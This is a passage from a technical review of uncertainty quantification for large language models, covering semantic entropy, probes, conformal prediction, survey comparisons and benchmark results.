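$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}.$$

Scores computed with natural logarithms are in nats, and 0.80 nats is about 1.16 bits. The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 nats if each had a different meaning.

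Now suppose that the seven Warsaw answers all have different wordings, such as "Warsaw", "In Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw", while the two Paris answers are identical. A program that compared exact strings would find nine different answers and an entropy of 2.16 nats, close to the maximum, although the model named the same city seven times out of ten. The excess has a simple source:

$$\underbrace{2.16}_{\text{strings}} = \underbrace{0.80}_{\text{meanings}} + \underbrace{1.36}_{\text{wordings of one meaning}}.$$

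The last term gives no information about where Marie Curie was born. Liang and colleagues measured this kind of variation in real answers and found it only weakly related to whether the answers were right, which supports discarding the term.

Grouping can also go wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in different groups and the model looked uncertain. Yet the answers were compatible, and the difference in precision wouldn't matter for most purposes.

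Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai fit this description and would have the highest semantic entropy possible for three samples, 1.10 nats. If the model repeats the same error every time, the entropy is 0, so the method can't detect it.

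A longer text needs more steps because it contains many claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them automatically into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times without seeing the biography's version, and the program computed the entropy over the three answers and the original claim. A claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. At two questions per claim, a biography with seven claims would need 42 more answers, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

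### What ten samples miss

Ten is a small sample for estimating entropy. A meaning with a true probability of 5% will be missing from all ten samples about 60% of the time, and the formula then assigns it zero probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared discrete semantic entropy at various sample sizes with a reference value from 100 samples and token probabilities, and found that the usual calculation gave values that were too low on average.

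Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a limited number of sightings. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. With $f_1$ meanings seen exactly once in $n$ samples, the Good–Turing rule estimates that the observed meanings cover a share $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$ of the distribution. A corrected entropy is then

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \log(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n},$$

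where $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed share of meaning $i$. Multiplying by $\hat{C}$ leaves room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that size appears at all in $n$ samples, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings, which stand in for others like them. Only Kraków appears once in the Marie Curie samples, so $\hat{C}$ is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

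McCabe and colleagues improved the estimate of coverage by combining this rule with a second estimate of the number of meanings. Their version estimated the entropy with a smaller average squared error than the uncorrected one in all twenty combinations of five models and four question sets. A better estimate of the entropy would help a user only to the extent that entropy correlates with the model's errors.

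Another difficulty is that the score depends on which distribution the samples come from. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) separates the probabilities that the model itself gives to whole answers from the distribution that a sampling procedure produces. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the more likely tokens at each step, so even an unlimited number of samples would not reproduce the model's full distribution. Temperature also changes the distribution. Suppose a model asked about Marie Curie gives the single tokens "Warsaw", "Paris" and "Kraków" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats, although the model itself has not changed. Entropies from systems with different sampling settings are therefore not comparable.

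Other recent variants change the sampling or the probabilities. According to Liang and colleagues, SDLG (2025) steers the model towards answers with different meanings, so fewer samples repeat Warsaw, and SRE-UQ (2026) adjusts the token probabilities before computing semantic entropy.

### Graphs and kernels

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. Graph methods replace this decision with a degree of similarity. Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who drew the distinction between uncertainty and confidence, treat each sampled answer as a node in a network. The link between answers $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. One of their scores, EigV, is

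$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_i),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well its parts are connected. Each completely separate cluster contributes an eigenvalue of zero. If similarities are all 0 or 1, the score simply counts the clusters, so the Marie Curie answers get 3.

The advantage of EigV is that it can account for partial agreement. If one answer is "1998", another is "1 October 1998", and the entailment probability is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, the weight is 0.5 and EigV is 1.33. The two answers therefore count as somewhat more than one meaning, but fewer than two. The disadvantage is that EigV can ignore how evenly the samples are spread. A split of four, three and three between the cities would also score 3, although the model would be much less certain of Warsaw, whereas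 semantic entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.09 nats.

Kernel methods keep both the degrees of similarity and the sizes of the groups. Kernel language entropy, from 2024, puts the similarities into a matrix $K$, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and takes the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

$$H(K) = -\sum_i \mu_i \log \mu_i,$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. With similarities of 0 and 1, the eigenvalues for the Marie Curie answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 plus zeros, and the result is again 0.80 nats. For the two dates, with a similarity of 0.5, it is 0.56 nats, compared with 0.69 if they counted as unrelated. The published method builds its matrix from a similarity graph in a more elaborate way. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty, includes a related method called spectral entropy, which gets the similarities from a model that turns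 each answer into a list of numbers.

Graded similarity makes sense when answers partly agree, but someone has to choose the similarity measure and kernel settings. McCabe and colleagues consider this a drawback of kernel methods, because an entropy over three named cities is easier to interpret and check than the eigenvalues of a matrix.

### Hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers and update this list at each layer. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state. The final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, but it may also contain information about the model's uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text.

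The most common way to extract this information is a probe, a small model that engineers train to predict whether the answer is right. They collect many questions with known answers, record the hidden state $h$ for each and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ in

$$\hat{p}(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

After that, scoring a new answer takes almost no additional computation. But it requires access to the network's internal values, so outside users of most commercial models cannot use this method.

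Kadavath and colleagues trained an early version, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It predicts from the question alone how often the model's sampled answers will be right. For the Marie Curie question, the target would be 0.7. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer. It partly generalized from trivia to arithmetic and code, but it was poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

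Probes typically do worse when the test questions come from a different collection than the training questions. This happened to the simple probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained on the final hidden state. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it doesn't have this problem. Semantic entropy probes, from 2024, are a compromise between the two methods. They are trained to predict a question's semantic entropy, so training needs many samples but no answer key. Once trained, they need a single pass through the network instead of ten samples. Like semantic entropy, they would presumably miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

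In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) estimated uncertainty from how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. They fitted one set of linear models to questions the language model had answered correctly and another to questions it had got wrong. For a new question, they checked which set better predicted the changes between layers, and a final regression combined these comparisons into one score. On multiple-choice questions, the method improved only slightly on a simpler probe of the unprocessed hidden states.

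Covariance measures don't need labelled answers. INSIDE, from 2024, samples several answers, takes a hidden state from a middle layer for each and computes how these states vary together. With $M$ answers and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite and $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant grows as the states spread out in more directions, so ten similar answers score low and ten unrelated ones score high. It avoids grouping answers by meaning, but it still needs repeated sampling. Liang and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, where every answer is a single letter and the hidden states are nearly identical.

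*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes a method that avoids resampling. As the model writes one answer, the program stores the hidden states from its upper layers. For each token, it mixes these states many times with random weights, converts the mixtures into token probabilities and measures the remaining uncertainty. This takes much less computation than generating ten answers, but the mixtures only capture variation around one answer, so they could easily miss an alternative that the model would have reached through a different first word.

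### Where uncertainty can be observed

Liang and colleagues (November 2026) asked what each kind of access to a model can reveal about its uncertainty. They distinguished four places to look, in the order a model computes them: each network component's update to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings.

Each of these quantities can be computed from the one before it, but not the reverse. The hidden state is the sum of the updates, and different updates can have the same sum. Converting the hidden state to token probabilities removes its overall size, and grouping answers by meaning removes their wording. No method can recover what an earlier step has discarded. For example, if one model gives ten samples that all mean Warsaw and another gives ten that all mean Paris, both have a semantic entropy of zero, so this number alone can't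 show which model is right, though a probe of the hidden states might.

To find out how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether answers were correct. They started with features from the meanings of 20 sampled answers and added features from the earlier stages one at a time. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on two sets of open questions (TriviaQA and PopQA) and one multiple-choice test (MMLU):

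| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Also component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The gains are small, and they were smaller for the other two models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the complete set of features raised the TriviaQA score only from 0.882 to 0.900. The slight fall in the last row for PopQA doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns what information is present, not how much of it a particular probe can use. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, where sampling methods are weakest.

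Every probe in this experiment also had the features from the 20 samples, so the results show what internal information adds to sampling, not that a probe can replace it. Someone who already draws 20 samples gains a little from also using the network's hidden states. The practical case for hidden states is stronger for someone who can't draw that many samples but has labelled questions similar to the ones that users will ask.

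### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts a score from any of these families into a set of answers with a coverage guarantee. It needs a calibration set of questions with known right answers. Suppose there are 99 questions and the aim is 90% coverage. For each question, the program computes a score that is high when the right answer looks unlikely, such as one minus that answer's share of the samples. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold $q$. In general, with $n$ questions and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, it takes the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

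For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than $q$. If $q$ is 0.85, an answer needs a share of at least 15%, so the set for Marie Curie is {Warsaw, Paris}. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the right answer is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, because a poor score leads to larger sets instead of lower coverage. It requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. A threshold set on trivia questions therefore comes with no guarantee for medical ones.

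The probability is also an average over questions. A system could reach 90% coverage by covering easy questions every time and hard ones only half the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that this particular set has a 90% chance of containing Marie Curie's birthplace.

With free text, the model may also never produce the right answer in any sample. The right answer's share is then zero and its score is 1. If this happens for ten or more of the 99 calibration questions, the threshold becomes 1 and the set has to include every possible answer, sampled or not. The guarantee still holds, but the set is useless. Liang and colleagues list conformal versions of most of the scores above, including versions for sample frequencies (2024) and reasoning tasks (2026), and note that researchers report the sets' average size along with their coverage.

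## What the surveys of uncertainty estimation cover and leave out

Researchers regularly publish surveys to collect and sort the many methods for scoring uncertainty. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues compared their own survey with 17 earlier surveys, benchmark papers and position papers. Surveys are good evidence of what researchers have studied and which problems they group together, but much weaker evidence of which method works best, partly because most don't test anything. Liang and colleagues counted only four of the 17 that included an experimental comparison.

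### The same methods under different headings

Xia and colleagues sort methods by how a program obtains an uncertainty score. It can prompt the model to state its confidence (verbalizing methods), read token probabilities or hidden states (latent information), compare samples (consistency), or group the samples by meaning first (semantic clustering). They cover only methods that apply while a trained model is answering, and leave out calibration methods and any that need extra data or changes to the model, such as trained probes and conformal prediction. Most of the remaining methods are easy to apply to a new model, but the survey doesn't explain how to turn a score that ranks answers well into a trustworthy probability.

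*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods mainly by the source of the uncertainty. Input uncertainty comes from an unclear prompt, reasoning uncertainty from the steps towards an answer, and parameter uncertainty from gaps in what the model learned. Prediction uncertainty is the variation between sampled answers. The survey also sorts methods by how much computation they need, for example whether they require one answer or many.

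Prediction uncertainty doesn't fit well in this list because variation between samples is a symptom that any of the listed causes of doubt, such as an unclear prompt or a gap in training, could produce. Yet 21 of the 35 entries in Liu and colleagues' table of methods deal only with prediction uncertainty. For these methods, the classification doesn't show why a model is unsure.

*Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers sources of uncertainty from the collection of training text to the finished answer. These include typing errors in the data, the choice of network architecture, disagreement between the people who label examples, and the temperature setting. The paper separates these from output uncertainty, which is the difficulty a person has in using the text. For example, a model may give a doctor several possible diagnoses with no evidence for any of them.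 This is the broadest of these schemes, but it is hard to use for measurement. According to the paper's own comparison of four families of methods, none can identify the source of a model's uncertainty.

Shorinwa and colleagues sort methods for estimating uncertainty into four families. Three use token probabilities, stated confidence and similarity of meaning, respectively. The fourth is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. They describe its connection to uncertainty as largely unexplored, but about a year later Liang and colleagues listed 69 methods that read hidden states or component updates.

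Surveys classify the same methods differently, which affects what a reader can conclude about each family of methods. P(True) is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when judging its own answer. Xia and colleagues classify it as a latent information method, Beigi and colleagues as self-evaluation, and Liu and colleagues as prediction uncertainty. The surveys also differ on semantic entropy. Beigi and colleagues place it among methods based on token probabilities, and criticise that family for measuring the form of language instead of truth. Semantic entropy doesn't measure truth either, but it is designed to remove differences of form, so half of the criticism doesn't apply to it.

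The table also includes *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey about models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by searching the web or calling other programs.

| Survey | Scope and sorting | Own experiments | Ambiguous questions | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Methods used while answering, by how they compute the score | 12 methods, one model, seven datasets | A source of aleatoric uncertainty | Confidence words as an alternative to numbers |
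| Liu and colleagues | Methods with and without training, by source of uncertainty and cost | None; reviews datasets | Input uncertainty, with three methods | Stated confidence as one kind of estimate |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | Methods and applications, including robots, by type of method | None; reviews datasets | Main examples of aleatoric uncertainty involve chance | Training that matches hedges to accuracy |
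| Beigi and colleagues | Sources of uncertainty, by stage in a model's life | None | Mainly words with several meanings in training text | Doubts about how to interpret "I think" |
| Liang and colleagues | 159 papers, by where in the computation a method looks | Probes on three models | Part of "underspecification", the target of three papers | Faithfulness, the target of six papers |
| *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* | 120 core papers, by source, method and stage of a task | Four models, up to 50 steps | A reason to ask for clarification | Tests stated confidence during tasks |

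### Twelve methods on one model

Xia and colleagues tested their twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For each question, the model generated a final answer at temperature 0.1, where its output varies little, and then 20 more answers at temperature 1 for the methods that need samples. They also used the model to judge whether each final answer meant the same as the reference answer.

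They reported AUROC and a second measure, AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. To draw this curve, one discards the least confident answers a few at a time and plots the accuracy of the rest. The area is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. A useless score leaves the accuracy unchanged on average, so its AUARC is simply the model's accuracy $a$. A perfect score discards every wrong answer before any right one. If $k$ is the share of answers that remain, its AUARC is

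$$\int_0^a 1\,dk + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{k}\,dk = a(1 - \ln a).$$

A model with 50% accuracy can therefore have an AUARC of about 0.85 at best, and 0.50 if the score is useless. Comparing AUARC values from different question sets is misleading, because even a useless score gets a high value on an easy set. AUROC doesn't have this problem, since a useless score gets 0.5 however easy the questions are.

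No method did best on all five main question sets:

| Question set | Type | Best results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 multiple-choice questions that invite misconceptions | Stated confidence | Perplexity and INSIDE, close to chance |
| SciQ | 1,000 multiple-choice science questions | Most methods, including P(True) | Perplexity, close to chance |
| TriviaQA | 2,000 open trivia questions | Entailment similarity (AUROC), discrete semantic entropy (AUARC) | Stated confidence and perplexity |
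| GSM8K | About 1,320 school mathematics problems | Entailment similarity and both forms of semantic entropy | INSIDE, below chance |
| SimpleQA | 2,000 difficult factual questions | Stated confidence and P(True) (AUROC), length-normalised entropy (AUARC) | Entailment similarity and discrete semantic entropy |

Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the tokens. Entailment similarity measures consistency using the probability that one answer entails another, and INSIDE measures the spread of hidden states across samples.

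Some of the differences are large enough to matter in practice. On GSM8K, entailment similarity and semantic entropy each ranked answers well enough that the most confident fifth were all correct. On SciQ, the model was already right about 95% of the time, so even a perfect uncertainty score could only have raised the AUARC from 0.95 to just under 1.

Xia and colleagues explain the pattern by the type of uncertainty. In their view, multiple-choice questions mostly leave epistemic uncertainty, which a model can report when asked. Open questions add variation in the answers, which methods that use entailment can remove. SimpleQA is a problem for this explanation, because its questions are open and the entailment methods did badly on it. They suggest that these methods fail when the model knows too little. This is plausible, but the experiment can't test it well, because the question sets differ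 in subject, difficulty and format at once, and any of these could have caused the change in ranking.

The poor result for perplexity on multiple-choice questions is surprising, since token probabilities usually work well when the answer is a single letter. The answer format may be responsible. In the example that Xia and colleagues print for each multiple-choice set, the expected answer is a letter followed by the full text of the option. If the model also wrote out the option, the easily predicted copied words would lower the perplexity even when the model was uncertain about the letter, as five easy words did in the sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace.

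Two further tests covered email subject lines and translation from German to English. For subject lines, the best AUROC was only 0.593, a tie between length-normalised entropy and one of the similarity scores. For translation, P(True) came first with 0.688. The best AUARC values, 0.439 and 0.881, are much further apart, mostly because the model is more accurate at translation. Methods that ranked answers at about chance still got AUARC values near 0.36 and 0.80, which must be close to the model's accuracy on the two tasks. The formula then gives maximum values of roughly 0.73 and 0.98, so the best methods achieved about a fifth of the possible gain for subject lines and a little under half for translation.

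Xia and colleagues attribute the weak results for subject lines to high epistemic uncertainty. Another explanation is that an email can have several good subject lines. In the prompt they print, they ask the judge whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. A judge given this prompt would mark a good subject line as wrong if its meaning differed from the expected one, and no measure of the model's knowledge could predict these errors.

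### Why the surveys can't settle which method is best

Beigi and colleagues also rate the accuracy of methods as "high" for those based on a network's internal values, "low" for token probabilities and consistency, and "very low" for self-evaluation. These ratings are relative and based on the general idea behind each family of methods, not on test results. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, two forms of self-evaluation had the best AUROC on SimpleQA, while INSIDE, which uses internal values, did no better than chance on two question sets. This doesn't refute the ratings, because many internal methods are trained probes, which Xia and colleagues left out, but it makes the accuracy ratings in such a table hard to rely on.

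Shorinwa and colleagues report that one paper found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, while other empirical work generally favoured token-based methods. Both findings can be correct, since which method works better probably depends on the model, the prompt and the questions.

Even results on the same questions can be hard to compare. Liang and colleagues note that some researchers accept an answer only if it matches the reference word for word, while others accept any answer with the same meaning. A method that ignores wording will look worse under the first rule. Liu and colleagues warn that this choice strongly affects an experiment's conclusions, especially for free text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adds that a score can look informative just because it tracks length. For example, longer answers have lower likelihood, so if they are also wrong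 more often, likelihood will predict errors even if it contains no other useful information.

A survey can help someone rule out methods that need more access to the model than its provider gives, but choosing among the rest requires testing them on questions like those users will ask.

### Confidence over many steps

Most of the research in these surveys concerns a single question and answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* covers the case where a model takes a series of steps and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. It gives a simple example showing that multiplying the confidences at each step, a natural way to estimate the chance of success, can give the wrong estimate even if every step is perfectly calibrated.

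Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the model states 50% for both. The product is 25%. If both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the task actually succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds. In general, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success probabilities, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of the two outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure), and $\rho$ their correlation. Then

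$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i).$$

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time would both succeed 81% of the time if they were independent, but 85.5% of the time if their correlation were 0.5. Single-step confidences don't show how correlated the steps are, so someone who wants a confidence for the whole task has to check it against results on whole tasks.

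In the survey's experiments with ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, success was positively correlated across steps for both models tested, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance of overall success after the first few steps. In chains of questions, a positive correlation appeared in only one of four conditions, and its margin of error barely excluded zero. The effect seems real when later steps use the results of earlier ones, but its size elsewhere is unclear.

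The survey also proposes measuring calibration separately at several points in a task. In tests on four models with tasks of up to 50 steps, the models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all points hid overconfidence late in the task, when an agent may be about to do something it can't undo. The calibration error for a whole run could therefore look acceptable despite this overconfidence.

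Even a well-calibrated chance of failure doesn't determine when to interrupt. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, while sending an email to the wrong person isn't. The survey therefore defines the advantage of an intervention $i$, given the history $h_t$ of the task so far, as

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\, h_t],$$

where $U$ is the usefulness of the outcome, including any cost of the interruption. Asking the user a question is one such intervention. It could be worthwhile at a 5% risk of failure before sending an email and a waste of time at 30% before opening a file. This is a better criterion than a fixed threshold on uncertainty, but the survey notes that researchers have no standard way to estimate it.

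### Ambiguity as a source, but rarely as a target

Uncertainty can't be labeled directly, so researchers test an uncertainty score by how well it predicts something they can label. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues examined, 146 used correctness, or whether the answer matched a reference. Eleven used grounding, or whether the answer relies on a supplied document, and six used faithfulness, or whether a model's own signals of uncertainty agree with each other. Only three used what Liang and colleagues call underspecification, a fault in the question itself. Some papers had more than one target.

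Work on ambiguity may be even rarer than this figure suggests, because underspecification also includes questions with no valid answer and inputs unlike anything in the training data. One of the three papers tests whether a question is answerable by measuring how far its hidden state lies from those of questions the model can answer. A question with two good readings could easily pass this test.

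Counting papers by target may miss relevant research. Liang and colleagues list *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, a 2023 paper by Cole and colleagues, under correctness, even though it is about ambiguous questions. More than three papers may therefore have studied the subject, but the low count still suggests that researchers rarely ask whether a score can tell an ambiguous question from a clear one.

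A survey can also have gaps because of how its papers were found. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* acknowledges that its search terms came from its own categories. Such a search is more likely to miss work that uses different terms, so an almost empty category may be due as much to the search as to a lack of research.

Six of the 17 earlier works in Liang and colleagues' comparison target underspecified questions. The survey by Xia and colleagues isn't one of the six, although it lists ambiguous prompts as a source of uncertainty. Its opening illustration shows a model that answers a question, computes a confidence score and outputs "I do not know" if the score is below a threshold. For the question about colleges in Rochester, samples split between New York and Minnesota could easily produce a low score, and "I do not know" would then be a bad answer from a model that knows the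 colleges in both cities.

The illustration is only meant to show how a score can prevent convincing errors, and Xia and colleagues do discuss ambiguity elsewhere. They describe a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues that writes several clarified versions of a question, answers each one, and measures how much the answers differ between versions. This could reveal the two Rochesters. But the pipeline would combine the result with other doubt into a single number to compare with the threshold, losing the information about which clarification mattered.

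Xia and colleagues also call for a benchmark with varied question types, a range of difficulty and a controlled degree of ambiguity. They argue that the questions in existing datasets are always unambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with their own analysis of TriviaQA, where they attribute some of the uncertainty to ambiguity in the questions as well as the answers. They consider aleatoric uncertainty even higher for GSM8K, because a mathematics problem can be solved in many ways. But a clear problem still has only one interpretation. Their term "aleatoric" therefore covers both harmless variety in the answers and doubt about what the user wants, and a benchmark would need to vary these separately.

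Liu and colleagues recognise ambiguity more clearly. Their example is "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model couldn't answer without knowing the country. But only three of the 35 entries in their table measure input uncertainty. The first is the clarification method by Hou and colleagues, the second changes the worked examples in the prompt, and the third paraphrases the prompt or inserts meaningless tokens. The last two mainly test how sensitive a model is to the prompt's form, so they would miss the ambiguity of the Rochester question if the model always assumed New York.

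Beigi and colleagues discuss ambiguity mainly as a property of training text, where "bank" can mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. This may explain why a model misreads a word, but not how it should respond when the user's question is unclear. More helpfully, they criticize existing scores for not distinguishing between unclear inputs, missing knowledge and conflicting training data. Researchers also have no accepted ground truth for how much each cause contributes. Human labels can partly fill this gap, at least for ambiguity, because people can mark which questions have several readings without knowing anything about the model.

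Shorinwa and colleagues take their main examples of aleatoric uncertainty from chance, not from unclear questions. They also mention robots that ask a person for guidance when unsure, so they don't treat silence as the only response to a low score. According to Liang and colleagues' comparison, the survey of hallucination detection by Kang and colleagues covers correctness and grounding but not underspecification. That is a natural boundary for its subject, since a list of real colleges in New York contains no hallucination even if the user meant Minnesota.

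*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the most useful distinction, between ambiguous requests, which call for a clarifying question, and missing facts, which call for a search or a handover to someone else. It also notes that a single number isn't enough to choose among these responses, and cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) that even two numbers may be too few for agents. However, it labels ambiguous requests "aleatoric", the same term it uses for irreducible noise.

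### Wording and the people who read it

None of the 17 earlier works in Liang and colleagues' comparison has faithfulness as a target, and only six of the 159 papers do. Faithfulness is the target closest to faithful expression, the match between a model's wording and its measured confidence. Testing faithful expression doesn't require an answer key. If a model's response calls an answer "almost certain" but that answer appears in only half of its samples, the wording and the confidence don't match, whether or not the answer is right. Liang and colleagues also use "faithfulness" for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer, so some of the six papers may not be about hedges. In research on hallucination, the word often means agreement with a supplied document, which Liang and colleagues call grounding. A search for "faithfulness" will therefore return work on several different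 problems.

Shorinwa and colleagues describe various ways to train models to express confidence. They consider the lack of a number a drawback of verbal hedges, because users can't easily compare confidence across answers. In its October 2025 rules, however, OpenAI preferred conversational phrases to percentages by default. Percentages are no better than hedges for comparing answers if nearly every answer gets 90%, and Shorinwa and colleagues report that the percentages models state mostly fall between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

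Beigi and colleagues question whether a probability obtained from a phrase such as "I think" or "undoubtedly" can be validly interpreted. That depends partly on the reader, which in some training methods is another model. In LACIE, a method that Shorinwa and colleagues describe, a speaker model answers questions and a listener model rates how confident the answers sound. The training rewards the speaker based on the listener's rating and the correct answer. Researchers can collect far more ratings this way than they could from volunteers. But if the listener treats "probably" as 90% and people take it to mean 60%, the speaker will learn to use a word that misleads its users.

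## Benchmark tests on questions with one right answer

Most tests of uncertainty scores use questions with a single reference answer, such as trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. Researchers ask a model each question, mark its answer right or wrong, and check whether wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty scores. This lets them compare many methods on thousands of questions, but how the methods rank also depends on the questions, the marking and the summary statistic.

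### Answer length and marking

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared almost thirty methods under the same conditions. They used seven datasets for question answering, translation and summarization, and a separate test on biographies in four languages. Their main statistic was the prediction rejection ratio,

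$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where $A$ is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, with average answer quality in place of accuracy. It is the share of the possible gain that a score achieves. A perfect score gets 1, a useless one gets 0, and a misleading one can be negative. These are some results for two open models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, by length of answer:

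| Method | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Degree score | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The degree score, a relative of EigV, measures how much the sampled answers disagree on average. For the shortest answers, the plain probability does at least as well and needs no extra samples. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many papers leave out this baseline, which can make newer methods look more useful than they are. Length may not fully explain the pattern, because the longer answers also come from different tasks.

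The way answers are marked can also change how the methods rank. ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words, may give a high mark to an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not". AlignScore instead uses a language model to compare meanings. On summaries, one token-based score far outperformed all the others with ROUGE-L but had no such advantage with AlignScore. On translations, methods based on entailment clearly won with AlignScore, but no method clearly won with COMET, another quality measure. AlignScore may favour the entailment methods because both rely on models that compare meanings and could make similar mistakes.

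In the biography test, GPT-4 split each text into claims and checked them. Its verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time in English and 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The best method overall was claim-conditioned probability, which swaps individual words for the model's alternatives and checks whether the claim's meaning changes. Its AUROC was 0.74 for one English model but only 0.61 for the Chinese one. Plain token probability scored 0.65 for the same English model. Comparing whole samples is difficult here because another biography of the same person may not mention the claim.

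### Numbers, hedges and repeated answers

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They compared three confidence scores that need only one response: the average probability of the response's tokens, the confidence level the model stated as a number, and the strength of the model's hedges as rated by another language model. The score based on hedges was the best calibrated and the best at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

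This is encouraging for developers who want models to express uncertainty in words like "probably" rather than as percentages, but there are two reasons for caution. The token score covered the whole response, including any brief reasoning, so easily predicted words may have diluted it. The rating model also assigned high uncertainty to replies from small models that did not follow the instructions. Many of these replies were wrong, so the rating model's score partly reflected failure to follow instructions.

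Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that hedges were the weakest of four ways to get confidence from a model's text. They tested 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives averages over the three datasets with open questions, with calibration error in percentage points.

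| What the model gives | AUROC, one response | AUROC, five responses | ECE, one response | ECE, five responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then a number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Two candidate answers with numbers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Several candidates with numbers that sum to 100% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Hedges | 0.70 | 0.79 | 25.4 | 14.6 |

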